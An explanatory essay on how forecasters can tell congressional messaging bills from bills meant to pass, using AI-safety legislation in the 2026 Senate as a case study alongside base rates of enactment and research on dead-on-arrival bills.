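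The *AI Legislation Scorecard* (2024) from EPIC, a privacy group, grades bills rather than legislators. It looks for provisions such as testing obligations, bans on especially harmful uses and strong enforcement. A bill can get a grade without reaching the floor, so the grades avoid the bias from leaders choosing which bills get votes. An analyst can compare the grades of bills a senator sponsored with those of bills the senator voted against or tried to weaken. The grades still reflect EPIC's view of what a good bill contains, and a sponsor who expects a bill to die can include everything on EPIC's list without consequence.

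## Telling a messaging bill from a bill meant to pass

A sponsor who expects a bill to fail can make it as strict as any advocate would like, because no company or agency will have to deal with its effects. Before treating a strict AI bill as strong evidence of its sponsor's priorities, a forecaster should work out whether the sponsor was trying to pass it. Sponsors seldom admit that they weren't, so what they did for the bill besides publicizing it is usually better evidence than what they said.

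### Two definitions of a doomed bill

The political scientist Frances Lee describes a message vote as one in which a party brings an attractive-sounding idea to the floor, its own members support it, the other party opposes it, and nobody expects it to become law. Desrochers's *Why does Congress introduce bills never meant to become law?* describes a typical case from 2024. House Republicans held a vote on a bill to exclude noncitizens from the count used to divide House seats, though Democrats controlled the Senate and President Biden had threatened a veto. No Democrat supported it. The Republicans' House campaign committee then attacked Sharice Davids, a Kansas Democrat in a district it was targeting, for voting no.

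Gelman (2017), in *Rewarding Dysfunction*, sets three conditions for calling a bill dead on arrival (DOA):

- it has no chance of becoming law under the current governing coalition;
- it will not become law as part of another bill either;
- policymakers and outside observers alike know this.

Gelman distinguishes a DOA bill from an opening offer, which may be just as extreme but begins a negotiation.

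Lee's definition fits AI risk badly because it requires the parties to be on opposite sides. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal come from different parties, and when two Republican senators tried to pass AI bills on the floor in September 2026, other Republicans blocked them. Gelman's conditions fit better because they don't mention parties. The condition about other bills is the hard one to check, since a clause on shutting down AI systems could end up in a defense authorization act that nobody has written yet.

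All 270 dead-on-arrival (DOA) bills in Gelman's study, from 2003 to 2012, reached the floor, so majority leaders gave up scarce time for each one, which they don't do for a bill that a senator only introduces. Gelman argues that they did it mainly for allied interest groups, because voters rarely follow bills on subjects like farm dust. The groups' scorecards and campaign advertisements support this. Groups cited DOA bills more often to praise the majority's members than to punish them, and members got more political reward from these bills than from bills that could pass.

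### When a doomed bill still tells voters something

Gibbs, Crosson and Cameron (2021), in *Message Legislation and the Politics of Virtue Signaling*, ask why a voter would believe anything a legislator conveys through a bill that everyone knows will fail. Their model has one legislator and one voter, who dislikes a current policy and loses λ if it stays. The legislator is either a zealot, who dislikes the policy as much as the voter does, or a slacker, who doesn't care about it. Both types value holding office at b. The voter doesn't know the legislator's type and initially considers the two equally likely.

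1. The legislator introduces n bills to repeal the policy, each costing k in time and effort. Another lawmaker with a veto blocks them all, as everyone expected.
2. The voter notices the bills with probability ζ, which is high for issues that affect her directly.
3. She chooses between the legislator and a challenger, who is also a zealot with probability one half. Her other likes and dislikes, which the model treats as random, also affect her choice.
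4. After the election, the veto disappears with probability ρ. A zealot in office then repeals the policy, and a slacker does not bother.

A voter who is sure she has a zealot expects to gain λρ/2 by keeping him, and one who is sure she has a slacker expects to lose the same amount. If F is the cumulative distribution of her other likes and dislikes, introducing enough bills to convince her raises the legislator's chance of reelection by:

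gain = ζ × (2F(λρ/2) − 1)

A slacker would pay up to b × gain for this, so a zealot has to introduce enough bills to make copying him unprofitable:

n* = (b × gain) / k, rounded up

If λ is 4 and ρ is 0.5, then λρ/2 is 1, and F(1) is 0.84 under a standard normal distribution. If ζ is 0.4, the gain is about 0.27, and if b is 7, a slacker would put in up to 1.9 units of effort for it. If each bill takes 1 unit, a slacker would introduce one, so a single bill doesn't show that its sponsor is a zealot. Two bills take more effort than a slacker would put in. A zealot would introduce two because he also cares about being in office if the veto disappears. That is worth another 0.27 to him, which raises the effort he would put in to about 2.2 units.

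A zealot needs more bills when the signal is easier to copy. If templates and chatbots cut the effort of producing a bill to 0.1, he would need 20 bills instead of two. If ζ doubled to 0.8 because the issue was suddenly in the news, he would need four. By September 2026, AI bills had become easy to write and many people were watching. By this logic, a kill-switch bill introduced that month is weaker evidence of conviction than the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, introduced a year earlier.

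When voters pay little attention or the veto looks permanent, even a zealot may find doomed bills not worth sending, so voters learn nothing from their absence. In an earlier version of the model, *Virtue Signaling* (Gibbs and Cameron, 2020), legislators also send more doomed bills when they face a strong primary challenger. A forecaster should therefore be slow to conclude that a senator with a safe seat and no AI bill is indifferent to AI risk.

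Even a perfectly credible signal shows only the legislator's priorities, meaning how hard they would work for the bill if they had the opportunity. It doesn't change the bill's chances of passing.

Gibbs and colleagues tested the model on 1,007 bills from the five Congresses between 2007 and 2016. They placed each bill and the policy it would replace on a left–right scale, and called a bill non-viable if the lawmaker whose consent it most needed would like the existing policy at least as much. Most of the bills were non-viable. Members were more likely to sponsor non-viable bills on issues tied to large industries in their districts, especially if they were in the minority party. For minority members, the probability of sponsoring one rose from near zero to almost 20 percent on the most salient issues. Members far from the chamber's center also sponsored more non-viable bills. Neither pattern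 appeared for viable bills.

Contrary to one prediction, members of the minority did not introduce noticeably more doomed bills when their party looked likely to win the next majority. The measure was crude, since a new majority may still face a hostile president, but the result is a reason not to assume that Democrats wrote their September 2026 AI bills because they expected to win in November.

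The test is also a poor guide to AI bills because it places every bill on a single left–right scale, so it could easily misclassify one that Hawley and Blumenthal both support. It covers only bills on which interest groups had taken positions, so it probably leaves out the most obscure ones.

### Signs that a sponsor is trying to pass a bill

Under the model, one sign that a sponsor wants a bill to pass is an act that would be wasted effort for someone who only wanted attention. Recruiting cosponsors is the most visible of these signs and among those that take the least effort. Laurel Harbridge-Yong, Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman found in *The Bipartisan Path to Effective Lawmaking* (2023) that members who attract more cosponsors from the other party get further with their bills. Part of the reason is probably that these members write more moderate bills.

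William Bernhard and Tracy Sulkin's *Commitment and Consequences* (2013) studies House members who cosponsored a bill and then voted against it. Members seldom do this, and those who do have more trouble attracting cosponsors to their own bills afterward. Cosponsorship is therefore a fairly reliable promise of a yes vote. But a member can break the promise only if the bill reaches a vote, so cosponsoring a bill that leaders will never schedule carries almost no risk. A committee may also rewrite the text first, which gives a cosponsor a respectable reason to change sides. If ten more Republicans cosponsored the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a forecaster would learn a lot about their positions but very little about their priorities.

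A companion bill, the same text introduced in the other chamber, is evidence that the sponsor has thought about the whole route to enactment. The evidence is weak if the partner is a close ally, who can introduce a bill as easily as the sponsor can. It is stronger if the partner sits on the right committee or belongs to the other party. Forecasters should also check that the texts match. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a bipartisan House bill that would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a dangerous AI system slowed or shut down. A Senate bill on the same idea with a different name and author would show only that both sponsors are interested in the issue, until somebody merges the two bills.

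A seat on the committee that will receive the bill gives a sponsor colleagues to bargain with and a chair who may owe favors. Rob Woodall, a Georgia Republican, introduced a bill to abolish the federal income tax in every Congress from 2011 to 2020 without ever sitting on the tax-writing committee. But the lack of a seat is as much a sign of limited opportunity as of limited interest. According to *Warner Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children*, from Sen. Mark Warner's office, the Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act, a bill on children and AI chatbots whose sponsors include Hawley, Blumenthal and Warner. Hawley and Blumenthal both sit on Judiciary. Their testing bill went to Commerce, where neither has a seat, and it has not moved. Protecting children is also an easier subject, so committee membership explains only part of the difference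 in outcome.

A bill's text tends to pick up exemptions, phased deadlines and odd compromises when people bargain over it, and reads cleanly when they haven't. A cost estimate is a good sign mainly when the sponsor gets it before any markup, because somebody was then probably planning for the bill's passage. The Congressional Budget Office has to estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves, so an estimate after a markup adds no further evidence. Hearings and markups are mostly evidence about the chair, who schedules them, though a sponsor who keeps asking for one is showing some effort.

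Concessions are the strongest sign that a bill is meant to pass, because they can alienate the sponsor's allies and aren't needed to get a headline. A Republican who accepts a federal power to block AI models annoys part of the industry, and a Democrat who accepts limits on state laws annoys the groups that helped write those laws.

### Volden and Wiseman's effectiveness scores

A forecaster can also check how far a sponsor's bills usually advance. Volden and Wiseman's Legislative Effectiveness Score, from *Legislative Effectiveness in the United States Congress* (2014), tracks each member's bills through five stages: introduction, action in committee, action beyond committee, passage by the chamber and enactment. It gives commemorative bills, such as those naming post offices, a weight of 1, ordinary substantive bills 5, and major bills 10.

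score = (N / 5) × sum over the five stages of (member's points at that stage / whole chamber's points at that stage)

N is the number of members in the chamber, which makes the average score 1. Suppose the Senate's bills earn 20,000 points at introduction and 500 at enactment. Introducing one ordinary bill adds 20 × 5 / 20,000, or 0.005, to a senator's score. Getting that bill enacted adds 20 × 5 / 500, or 0.2, as much as introducing 40 bills. A senator therefore can't raise the score much by introducing bills and abandoning them.

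The score is useful for a first guess at whether a bill is meant to pass. A bill from a senator with a record of moving legislation deserves a higher starting estimate than the same bill from one whose bills always stop at introduction. But majority members and committee chairs score higher partly because of their positions, so a low score may show only that the sponsor was in the minority. The score also covers all subjects together, so a senator who often passes farm bills may score well without intending to pass one on AI. The original version gave no credit for text that Congress enacted inside someone else's bill, which is how Chuck Grassley got his drug-payment rules into law.

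### The Senate in September 2026

Five AI proposals competed for the Senate's attention that month. The Commerce Committee mattered most because it handles most legislation on the technology.

| Proposal | Status at the end of September | Sponsor on Commerce? | Partners | Bargaining over the text | Likely aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill (S. 2938) | Introduced September 29, 2025; no committee action | No, but one cosponsor is | One from each party at the start, a second Republican later | Little sign of any | A law, with no route to one |
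| Cruz–Klobuchar talks | No bill introduced | Yes, both; Cruz is chairman | One from each party, with the majority leader involved | A great deal | A law |
| Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act | Blocked in mid-September | No | A fellow Republican objected | Little time for any | Mostly a message |
| Sanders's ban on superintelligence | Announced September 3, unveiled September 23 | No | A House member from the same wing of the left | Little sign of any | A message, and a marker for later |
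| Warner's AI Safety Board bill | Blocked September 29 | No | Other Democrats | Stricter than Warner's July bill | Mostly a message, before an election |

None of the five had been through a markup, so the table can't separate them on that.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is the hardest to classify. PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, lists only two cosponsors, Blumenthal from the first day and Marsha Blackburn from March 19, 2026. Blackburn's support helped because she is the only one of the three on the Commerce Committee, but one new cosponsor in a year is slow progress. Still, the sponsors wrote to the leaders asking for a vote and kept raising the subject after the first round of publicity had passed. But Hawley is also practiced at getting attention. Desrochers reports that his office often announces a bill and releases the text later, which gets the bill into the news twice. An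 analyst might reasonably estimate a 60 percent chance that the two senators want this text, or something close to it, to become law soon, and a 5 percent chance that it will by the end of the Congress.

The Cruz–Klobuchar talks gave much stronger evidence of intent, though they left less for a bill tracker to find. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill as early as the next week. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) followed a day later. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Commerce Committee's top Democrat, had publicly raised concerns, but the talks were still the most likely source of a law that year. Stan reported that the negotiators' draft combined a power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws, so each side had accepted something its allies disliked.

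*Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that by September 16 the chance to act before the midterms had essentially passed. At the end of the month, Cruz told Everett and Gold that he was frustrated and that any markup would have to wait for the lame duck, the session between the election and the new Congress. Sponsors of a messaging bill rarely face such delays, because they can introduce it whenever they like without anyone's agreement.

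Cantwell's position is better evidence of whether a bill can become law than of anyone's sincerity. In October she outlined six principles for governing frontier AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). A chairman can get a bill through committee without the top Democrat's support, but finding 60 votes on the floor is harder when she is promoting a different framework.

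Senator John Kennedy's AI kill switch bill looks like a messaging bill, because he left little time to build support for it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported on September 15 that the Louisiana Republican planned to introduce a bill the next day requiring developers to include a way to shut down their systems. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported on September 17 that he had already asked for unanimous consent and failed. The House bill on the same idea looks more like one meant to pass, since its sponsors come from both parties. Lieu, the lead sponsor, was also privately urging Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan AI committee if they won the House, according to Solender. That pitch is better evidence of Lieu's priorities than the bill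 is, because a private pitch wins no votes back home.

Sen. Bernie Sanders's proposal comes closest to Gelman's definition of a dead-on-arrival (DOA) bill. It would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written rules, and allow prison terms of up to 20 years. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, noted that a Republican Congress had struggled to agree even on much milder bills. Sanders's office announced the forthcoming bill on September 3 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) covered the unveiling on September 23, with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, as the House sponsor.

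The definition of superintelligence also looks like one that nobody has bargained over. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, defines it to include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Companies could argue for years about whether the best models of 2026 already do that, and a drafter who expected to face their lawyers would probably have settled the question in the text. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, which fits Gelman's account that the audience for a doomed bill is a small group that cares intensely about the subject.

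### What a blocked request reveals

Warner's September 29 request for unanimous consent took little effort, and he had an unusually good reason to make it. He was running for reelection, and *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (Curi, 2026) had reported in July that he had made AI a defining issue of the race. He also had little hope of success. Two weeks earlier he had said of Congress, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

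The change between his two bills also suggests that the second was a messaging bill. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* summarizes his July bill, which would have required developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release. His September bill asked for a different body to get access at least 45 days before release. The bills differ in other ways, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a sponsor trying to win over Republicans would more likely have shortened the wait than doubled it.

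Warner knows how to get a bill through the Senate. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, reported that the Senate had passed two of his other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency. A senator who wants to pass something by unanimous consent normally settles objections in private first. Requesting unanimous consent on the floor when an objection is certain mainly puts the objector on record.

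That purpose isn't necessarily cynical. A senator who expects Congress to act only after a disaster has reason to prepare a text and put the request on record beforehand. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, made a similar case in October, telling Grube (2026), in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*, that Congress should write safety rules before something "horrifying" happens. An analyst might put the chance of Warner's request at 70 percent if AI safety was among his top priorities and 50 percent if it was mainly a campaign theme. The likelihood ratio is 1.4, which justifies a small adjustment toward the first explanation. The lame-duck session is a better test, since a senator who keeps working on the bill after the election has fewer reasons to pretend.

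Cruz's objection to Warner's bill left open whether he wanted a law of his own. His objection to another bill the next day offers a little more evidence. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) describes him blocking a bill by Blackburn that would let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes. Cruz may simply dislike new liability for technology companies. But he was also trying to assemble a federal AI package that overrides state laws, and he could offer to include bills that other senators badly want in exchange for their support. If Blackburn's bill passed alone, she would have one less reason to accept an override. If Cruz put a version of her bill into his own draft, that would favor the bargaining explanation.

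Rand Paul of Kentucky objected to Kennedy's bill, citing risks in the proposal and a need to understand AI regulation better, according to Bolt (2026), in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*. Paul objects to a wide range of bills that expand federal power, so he would probably have objected to a similar bill on another subject. An objection to an AI bill is better evidence of a senator's views on AI when that senator rarely objects to bills.

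An objection is almost no evidence about the rest of the chamber, because once one senator objects, everyone else who dislikes the bill can stay quiet. Neither blocked request indicates whether 60 senators could have agreed on a text.

### Bills that don't fit either label

Casey Burgat, a political scientist at George Washington University, told Desrochers that many sponsors of messaging bills want them to become law. In his view, a bill is a messaging bill if its sponsors know it won't become law. If he is right, a sponsor's sincerity doesn't show which type a bill is. Sanders may want a ban on superintelligence more than Cruz wants his package, but the ban is still the messaging bill of the two.

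Some sponsors also introduce a bill with no near-term chance of passing to start building support. Volden told Desrochers that a member who reintroduces a bill and gradually adds supporters sometimes gets it passed years later. Hawley's bill to ban TikTok from government devices followed a similar path. It made little progress at first, but in 2022 Congress included the ban in a larger national security bill. An analyst who had classified it as a messaging bill would have predicted its failure in the first Congress but not Hawley's continued work on it.

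A bill can also change type without any change to its text. Gelman's test depends on the current governing coalition, so the same proposal can be dead in one Congress and viable in the next. Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, 2027, as Hendrix and Jackson note in their article on the next Congress, but Donald Trump remains president and most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate. Sanders's ban therefore still almost certainly won't pass. Warner's bill has better prospects. The majority party chairs the committees, so a Democrat will replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee and schedule its markups, though Cruz will keep the power to object, like any other senator.

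The same change of control puts Hawley in the minority and Blumenthal in the majority. All of this Congress's bills expire, so someone will have to reintroduce the testing bill. The same text would deserve a much higher estimate than it did in September if Blumenthal reintroduces it as lead sponsor, with a colleague on Commerce and a request for a hearing, and a lower one if Hawley reintroduces it alone and announces it twice.

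## How often messaging bills become law

A bill with no chance of passing in one Congress can become viable when control changes, but few such bills become law. A forecaster estimating how few should start with the share of all bills that become law, because most bills fail whether or not their sponsors were trying to pass them.

### Base rates by stage

*US Congress Legislature*, from the legislative tracking service LegiScan, gives totals for the last three Congresses. Its figures for the current Congress run only to mid-2026.

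| Congress | Party control | Introduced | Completed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117th (2021–2022) | Unified, Democratic | 17,823 | 365 | 2.0% |
| 118th (2023–2024) | Divided | 19,315 | 275 | 1.4% |
| 119th (2025–2026), partial | Unified, Republican | 19,835 | 140 | 0.7% |

The introduced totals probably include resolutions, many of which could never become law, so the true share of bills enacted is somewhat higher. If such resolutions made up a tenth of the 117th Congress's total, its share would rise from 2.0 to 2.3 percent.

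Legis1, another tracker, counts 504 laws enacted in 2003–2004 and 274 in 2023–2024, the lowest total in modern history. Party control explains only part of the decline. Congress enacted 460 laws in 2007–2008, when Democrats ran both chambers and George W. Bush was president, but about a hundred fewer in 2021–2022, when Democrats controlled both chambers and the presidency.

Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024) described the next Congress, the 119th, as a test of whether split control or Republican infighting had caused the low count. Republicans then took the House, the Senate and the presidency, although Speaker Mike Johnson's majority was so small that at times he could lose only one vote, or none, and still pass a bill. The National Archives' *119th Congress* lists 72 public laws from the first session, and Legis1 counted 101 after 534 days. Legis1 thought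 this Congress might still overtake the last one, but noted that earlier Congresses had nearly doubled their totals from that point, which would give only about 200. A total that low would suggest that split control was not the main problem, though a count of laws is a crude measure because it gives President Trump's budget law the same weight as a bill naming a post office.

A bill's prospects are much better once it gets past committee. *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate* (Volden and Wiseman, 2024) tracked about 550 Senate bills per Congress that had either come out of committee or skipped it and received floor consideration. It also tracked the more than 700 House-passed bills per Congress that reached the Senate.

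| Fate | 2017–2018 (unified) | 2019–2020 (divided) | 2021–2022 (unified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Senate bills past committee** | | | |
| Became law on their own | 24% | 21% | 29% |
| Became law inside another bill | 7% | 10% | 18% |
| Passed the Senate only | 20% | 25% | 16% |
| Died in the Senate | 49% | 44% | 37% |
| **House-passed bills in the Senate** | | | |
| Became law on their own | 28% | 28% | 28% |
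| Became law inside another bill | 7% | 8% | 12% |
| Died with no Senate action | 56% | 61% | 56% |
| Other | 9% | 3% | 4% |

A bill has around a 2 percent chance of becoming law when it is introduced, and a Senate bill that gets past committee has a chance of between 31 and 47 percent. Most of the increase comes from selection, because chairs advance bills they already expect to pass. The higher rate is still useful for forecasting, which doesn't require knowing why these bills succeed.

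House passage is a weak sign that a bill will become law, since more than half of the bills the House passed died in the Senate without a hearing. Gelman's counts suggest that most of these were not messaging bills. His larger count is 270 dead-on-arrival (DOA) bills in ten years, or 54 per Congress. About 400 House-passed bills die each Congress with no Senate action, so even if every DOA bill had been among them, they would account for only about one in seven. The two studies cover different years, and parties may bring more doomed bills to the floor now. But the typical House bill that dies in the Senate is probably an ordinary one that no senator cared enough to move, so its failure is very little evidence about whether the sponsor was serious.

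### Gelman's study of doomed bills

Gelman's *Losing to Win* starts with bills that failed, whereas most research on Congress starts with bills that became law. It covers bills that majority leaders brought to the House or Senate floor between 2003 and 2012 although insiders knew they would fail. Gelman reported 226 such bills in a July 2020 summary for Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for general readers, compared with 270 for the same years in his 2017 article. The most likely reason for the difference is a stricter rule for which bills to include. Careful coders can disagree about whether everyone knew a bill would fail.

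Gelman based that judgment on what people expected at the time. His main example is the House Republicans' 2011 bill to repeal the Affordable Care Act. Before the first vote, a news report said that Senate Democrats would almost certainly block the bill and that President Obama would veto it if they didn't. Bargaining would not have changed this. For each bill in the 2020 study, he recorded when leaders scheduled it, whether interest groups supported it, and whether lawmakers enacted it the next time the party controlled Congress and the White House.

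The theory behind the study treats floor time as something that interest groups bid for with political support. A group may want a doomed bill that it would love to see enacted, or a milder one that could pass now. Leaders schedule whichever draws the higher bid. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the choice works:

1. The group values the doomed bill at 100 if it ever becomes law. It sees a 20 percent chance of that after the next election, so it will bid up to 20.
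2. It values the milder bill at 30. Congress is gridlocked, and the bill has a 50 percent chance of passing, so the group will bid up to 15. The doomed bill gets the floor time.
3. If gridlock eases and the milder bill's chance rises to 80 percent, the group will bid up to 24 for it, and the milder bill wins.
4. If the party's election prospects then improve, and the doomed bill's chance rises from 20 to 30 percent, the bid for it rises to 30 and it wins again.

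In theory, leaders should use dead-on-arrival bills most when they hope to win full control but don't have it yet. Gelman tested this by estimating how the probability that such a bill reaches the floor changes with the majority's election prospects. He ran the analysis on all bills and again on important bills only, adjusting for divided government, must-pass status, and whether the sponsor belonged to the majority or held a committee post. He concluded that parties advance these bills when they think they may soon win Congress and the White House but need more help from groups and activists to do it.

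The summer of 2020 fit this well. House Democrats were optimistic about the November elections and passed one bill after another that the Republican Senate would not take up. Senate Republicans had little hope of retaking the House and mostly avoided doing the same. Sauvageau's *Why does congress get nothing done?* quotes Gelman calling the situation "sort of like the perfect storm" for such bills.

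Gibbs and colleagues found no such pattern among individual minority members, but the two findings are compatible. A majority leader has limited floor time and must choose what to leave out, while a minority member can introduce a doomed bill at any time.

Within a Congress, leaders tend to start with the bills that have the greatest political value among those with no chance of becoming law. After taking the House in 2019, Democrats passed bills on guns, election rules, voting rights, drug prices and immigration months before they turned to D.C. statehood. The drug price bill had the support of AARP, the American Hospital Association and two progressive groups, a broad list for a bill with no chance. Democrats took up policing only after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd and weeks of protest followed. A forecaster could use the order of bills as a rough ranking of what the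 party thinks its allies want, provided that no outside event explains why a bill moved up.

In return, interest groups get the party's commitment to their version of the policy. A floor vote makes majority members agree on a text and go on record for it, so the party starts from the group's preferred version when it wins. Gelman's dissertation, *Why Bills Fail*, concludes that a formerly doomed bill is therefore more likely to become law once the majority party has unified government.

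In the 2020 summary, Gelman writes that most dead-on-arrival bills never pass, and that most of the Democrats' bills would fail even if the party won everything. He gives no percentage there, but he says that dozens of priorities would compete for time in a new unified government and that enacting three or four big ideas would be "very optimistic". If "dozens" means at least 24, four successes would be at most one in six. Since he thought four was optimistic, something near one in ten seems a fair estimate. That estimate is for a party's leading ideas, so the rate should be lower for a bill that only one senator cares about.

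### Whether the floor vote causes the later law

Gelman wrote that if House Democrats had put off the Justice in Policing Act until 2021, it would have had almost no chance of becoming law. Because they voted on it in 2020, he argued, the idea was almost guaranteed serious consideration under a unified Democratic government and had a much better chance of passing.

A vote on a doomed bill might help it become law later. Unified governments often last only two years, and a party that has already settled on a text can move in the first weeks. Members who have voted for a bill once also find it awkward to vote against it later. But leaders choose which doomed bills get a vote, and they would naturally choose the ones their members agree on and their allies care about. Those bills would do better later even if the vote had no effect.

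Suppose a party has 100 ideas. Thirty of them unite the party, and each has a 30 percent chance of becoming law if the party wins full control. The other 70 divide it, and each has a 3 percent chance. Before the party has full control, its leaders hold votes on 25 of the unifying ideas and 10 of the divisive ones.

| | Popular ideas | Divisive ideas | Expected laws | Share enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
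| Got an early floor vote | 25 | 10 | 7.8 | 22% |
| Got no early vote | 5 | 60 | 3.3 | 5% |

Ideas with an early vote become law more than four times as often, even though the example is constructed so that the vote has no effect. Among popular ideas alone, 30 percent become law with or without an early vote.

Separating the two explanations requires cases where something other than a bill's appeal decided whether it got a vote. One could compare bills that leaders had scheduled but dropped when the session ran out of days with similar bills that got a vote. Bills that get a vote because of a sudden event are less useful, because the event also changes how many people want the law. George Floyd's death made a policing vote more likely in 2020, but it would have made policing a priority in 2021 even if the House had not voted.

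The small number of transitions is another limit. After 2003, each party gained full control of the federal government only once before Gelman's book appeared, the Democrats in 2009 and the Republicans in 2017. Bills waiting for the same transition faced the same president, Senate margin and economy, so the 226 bills provide far fewer than 226 independent tests of what happens when a party wins.

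A little evidence suggests that floor procedure matters less than the bills themselves. *The Strategic Construction of the Legislative Agenda* (Bussing 2021) found that bills House leaders packaged together for the floor between 2011 and 2016 were no more likely to become law. This is only suggestive, because packaging bills is a different decision from whether to hold a vote at all.

The vote probably has some effect, mostly on how fast a new majority can act, but selection probably accounts for most of the difference. A forecaster who doesn't care about the cause can use the whole difference, but someone deciding whether to ask leaders for a vote that will fail next month should expect the vote to have a much smaller effect.

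### Bills that came back

The best-known messaging bills that became law did so soon after their party gained power. Democrats passed the Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act, which gives workers more time to sue over unequal pay, at the end of Bush's presidency, when it had no chance of becoming law. It was one of the first bills President Obama signed after the party won the 2008 election. Most of its findings were already in the 2007 version.

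The Good Authority article names two other laws that followed similar paths. The Family and Medical Leave Act, a Democratic bill that guarantees many workers unpaid leave, became law in 1993, within weeks of Bill Clinton's inauguration. In 2003, when Republicans again held both chambers and the White House, they enacted the Partial-Birth Abortion Ban Act, which outlaws one abortion procedure. Both illustrate the general point, but the years when they had no chance of becoming law came before Gelman's data begin, so only Ledbetter can be among the 226 bills.

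The Laken Riley Act is a more recent example. Named for a student killed in Georgia in 2024, it requires the detention of undocumented immigrants arrested for burglary, theft, larceny or shoplifting. The bill stalled while Democrats held the Senate and the White House, then became the first law of the 119th Congress. The U.S. Senate's *Commonly Searched for Legislation (119th Congress)* lists it as S. 5 and H.R. 29 and as Public Law 119-1. Republican leaders probably wanted it early, since both chambers had a version ready at the start and the bill numbers are low.

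Republicans could not have passed it alone, however. They held 53 Senate seats, and ending debate took 60 votes, so at least seven senators from the other side had to vote with them. The election removed the president and the majority leader who stood in the way, but unlike a bill that a party pushes through by itself, this one also needed some members of the losing party to stop blocking it.

The HALT Fentanyl Act, which permanently places chemical relatives of fentanyl in the most restricted class of drugs, also became law in 2025 after stalling in the previous Congress. It is a weaker example because few members of either party want to be seen opposing a fentanyl bill. Such a bill can stall because senators want to attach other things to it or because nobody makes time for it, and Gelman would not call a bill stalled for either reason dead on arrival.

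These bills share a few features that may have helped them pass. Each dealt with one subject and could be explained in a sentence. None required the party to design a large new program, and opponents had mostly stopped objecting by the time the bill could pass. But any list of famous successes will share some features, so a fair test must also include bills that failed.

### Bills that stayed dead

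Repealing the Affordable Care Act met all of Gelman's conditions in 2011 and had everything that his account says should help. House Republicans were on record after voting for repeal many times, and their allied groups cared about it intensely. President Obama vetoed a repeal bill in 2016. Repeal still failed in 2017, when Republicans controlled the House, the Senate and the presidency.

The most likely explanation is that the earlier votes had resolved less than they seemed to. A member who votes for repeal knowing that the president will veto it does not have to decide what happens to the people who would lose their insurance, which became the main question in 2017. A yes vote on a doomed bill is also weak evidence of how a member will vote when the same bill could become law, because a member who privately dislikes it has little reason to break with the party. The Ledbetter bill raised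 no comparable question, because its supporters knew from the start what it would do.

Repeal also shows why an analyst should decide whether to count bills or ideas. Suppose a party votes on ten bills to repeal a health law and one pay bill, and only the pay bill becomes law. Then 9 percent of the bills were enacted, but half of the ideas were. A forecaster asking about a particular proposal usually wants the share of ideas enacted, and needs to check whether a study reports that or the share of bills.

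The Democrats' bills from 2019 and 2020 are a fairer test of the theory, because Gelman made his predictions before the election, when Democrats held only the House. They then won the presidency and the Senate, which met the condition for his predictions.

| Prediction, July 2020 | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the bills would fail even under unified Democratic government | Most of them stalled in 2021 and 2022 | Right |
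| They would need an end to the Senate filibuster, or changes that won some Republican votes | The 60-vote requirement survived, and so did the deadlock on most of them | Right |
| The health bills pointed toward strengthening the Affordable Care Act, without a public insurance option | No public option became law | Right |
| Three or four big ideas would be a very optimistic total | Depends on which laws count as big, and on how closely they must match the earlier bill | Can't be scored |
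| The 2020 vote almost guaranteed a policing overhaul serious consideration and gave it a much better chance of becoming law | No federal overhaul of policing became law | Too vague to score |
| Without the 2020 vote, the policing bill would have had almost no chance in 2021 | The House did vote in 2020 | Can't be tested |

Base rates alone would have been enough to make the predictions that came true, since most bills fail and a party with fewer than 60 senators usually needs votes from the other party. Only the last two predictions would have distinguished Gelman's theory from base rates, and neither can be checked. That is no reason to reject the theory, because a bill whose chance of passing rose from 1 percent to 10 percent would still probably fail, and a single unified government can't show whether the chance rose.

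### What unified government adds

Messaging bills mostly have to wait for an election before they become law, so the effect of unified government on lawmaking matters a great deal, and researchers disagree about its size. *Divided Government and the Legislative Productivity of Congress, 1945-94* sorted all 17,663 public laws of that period into four levels of significance and found that divided government reduced the number of landmark laws by about 30 percent, which would mean that unified government produces about 1.4 times as many. Schneer (2016), in *How Electoral Institutions Shape Citizen Participation and Legislative Behavior*, estimates that unified control was associated with about one additional significant act per Congress in the nineteenth century and about four in later years.

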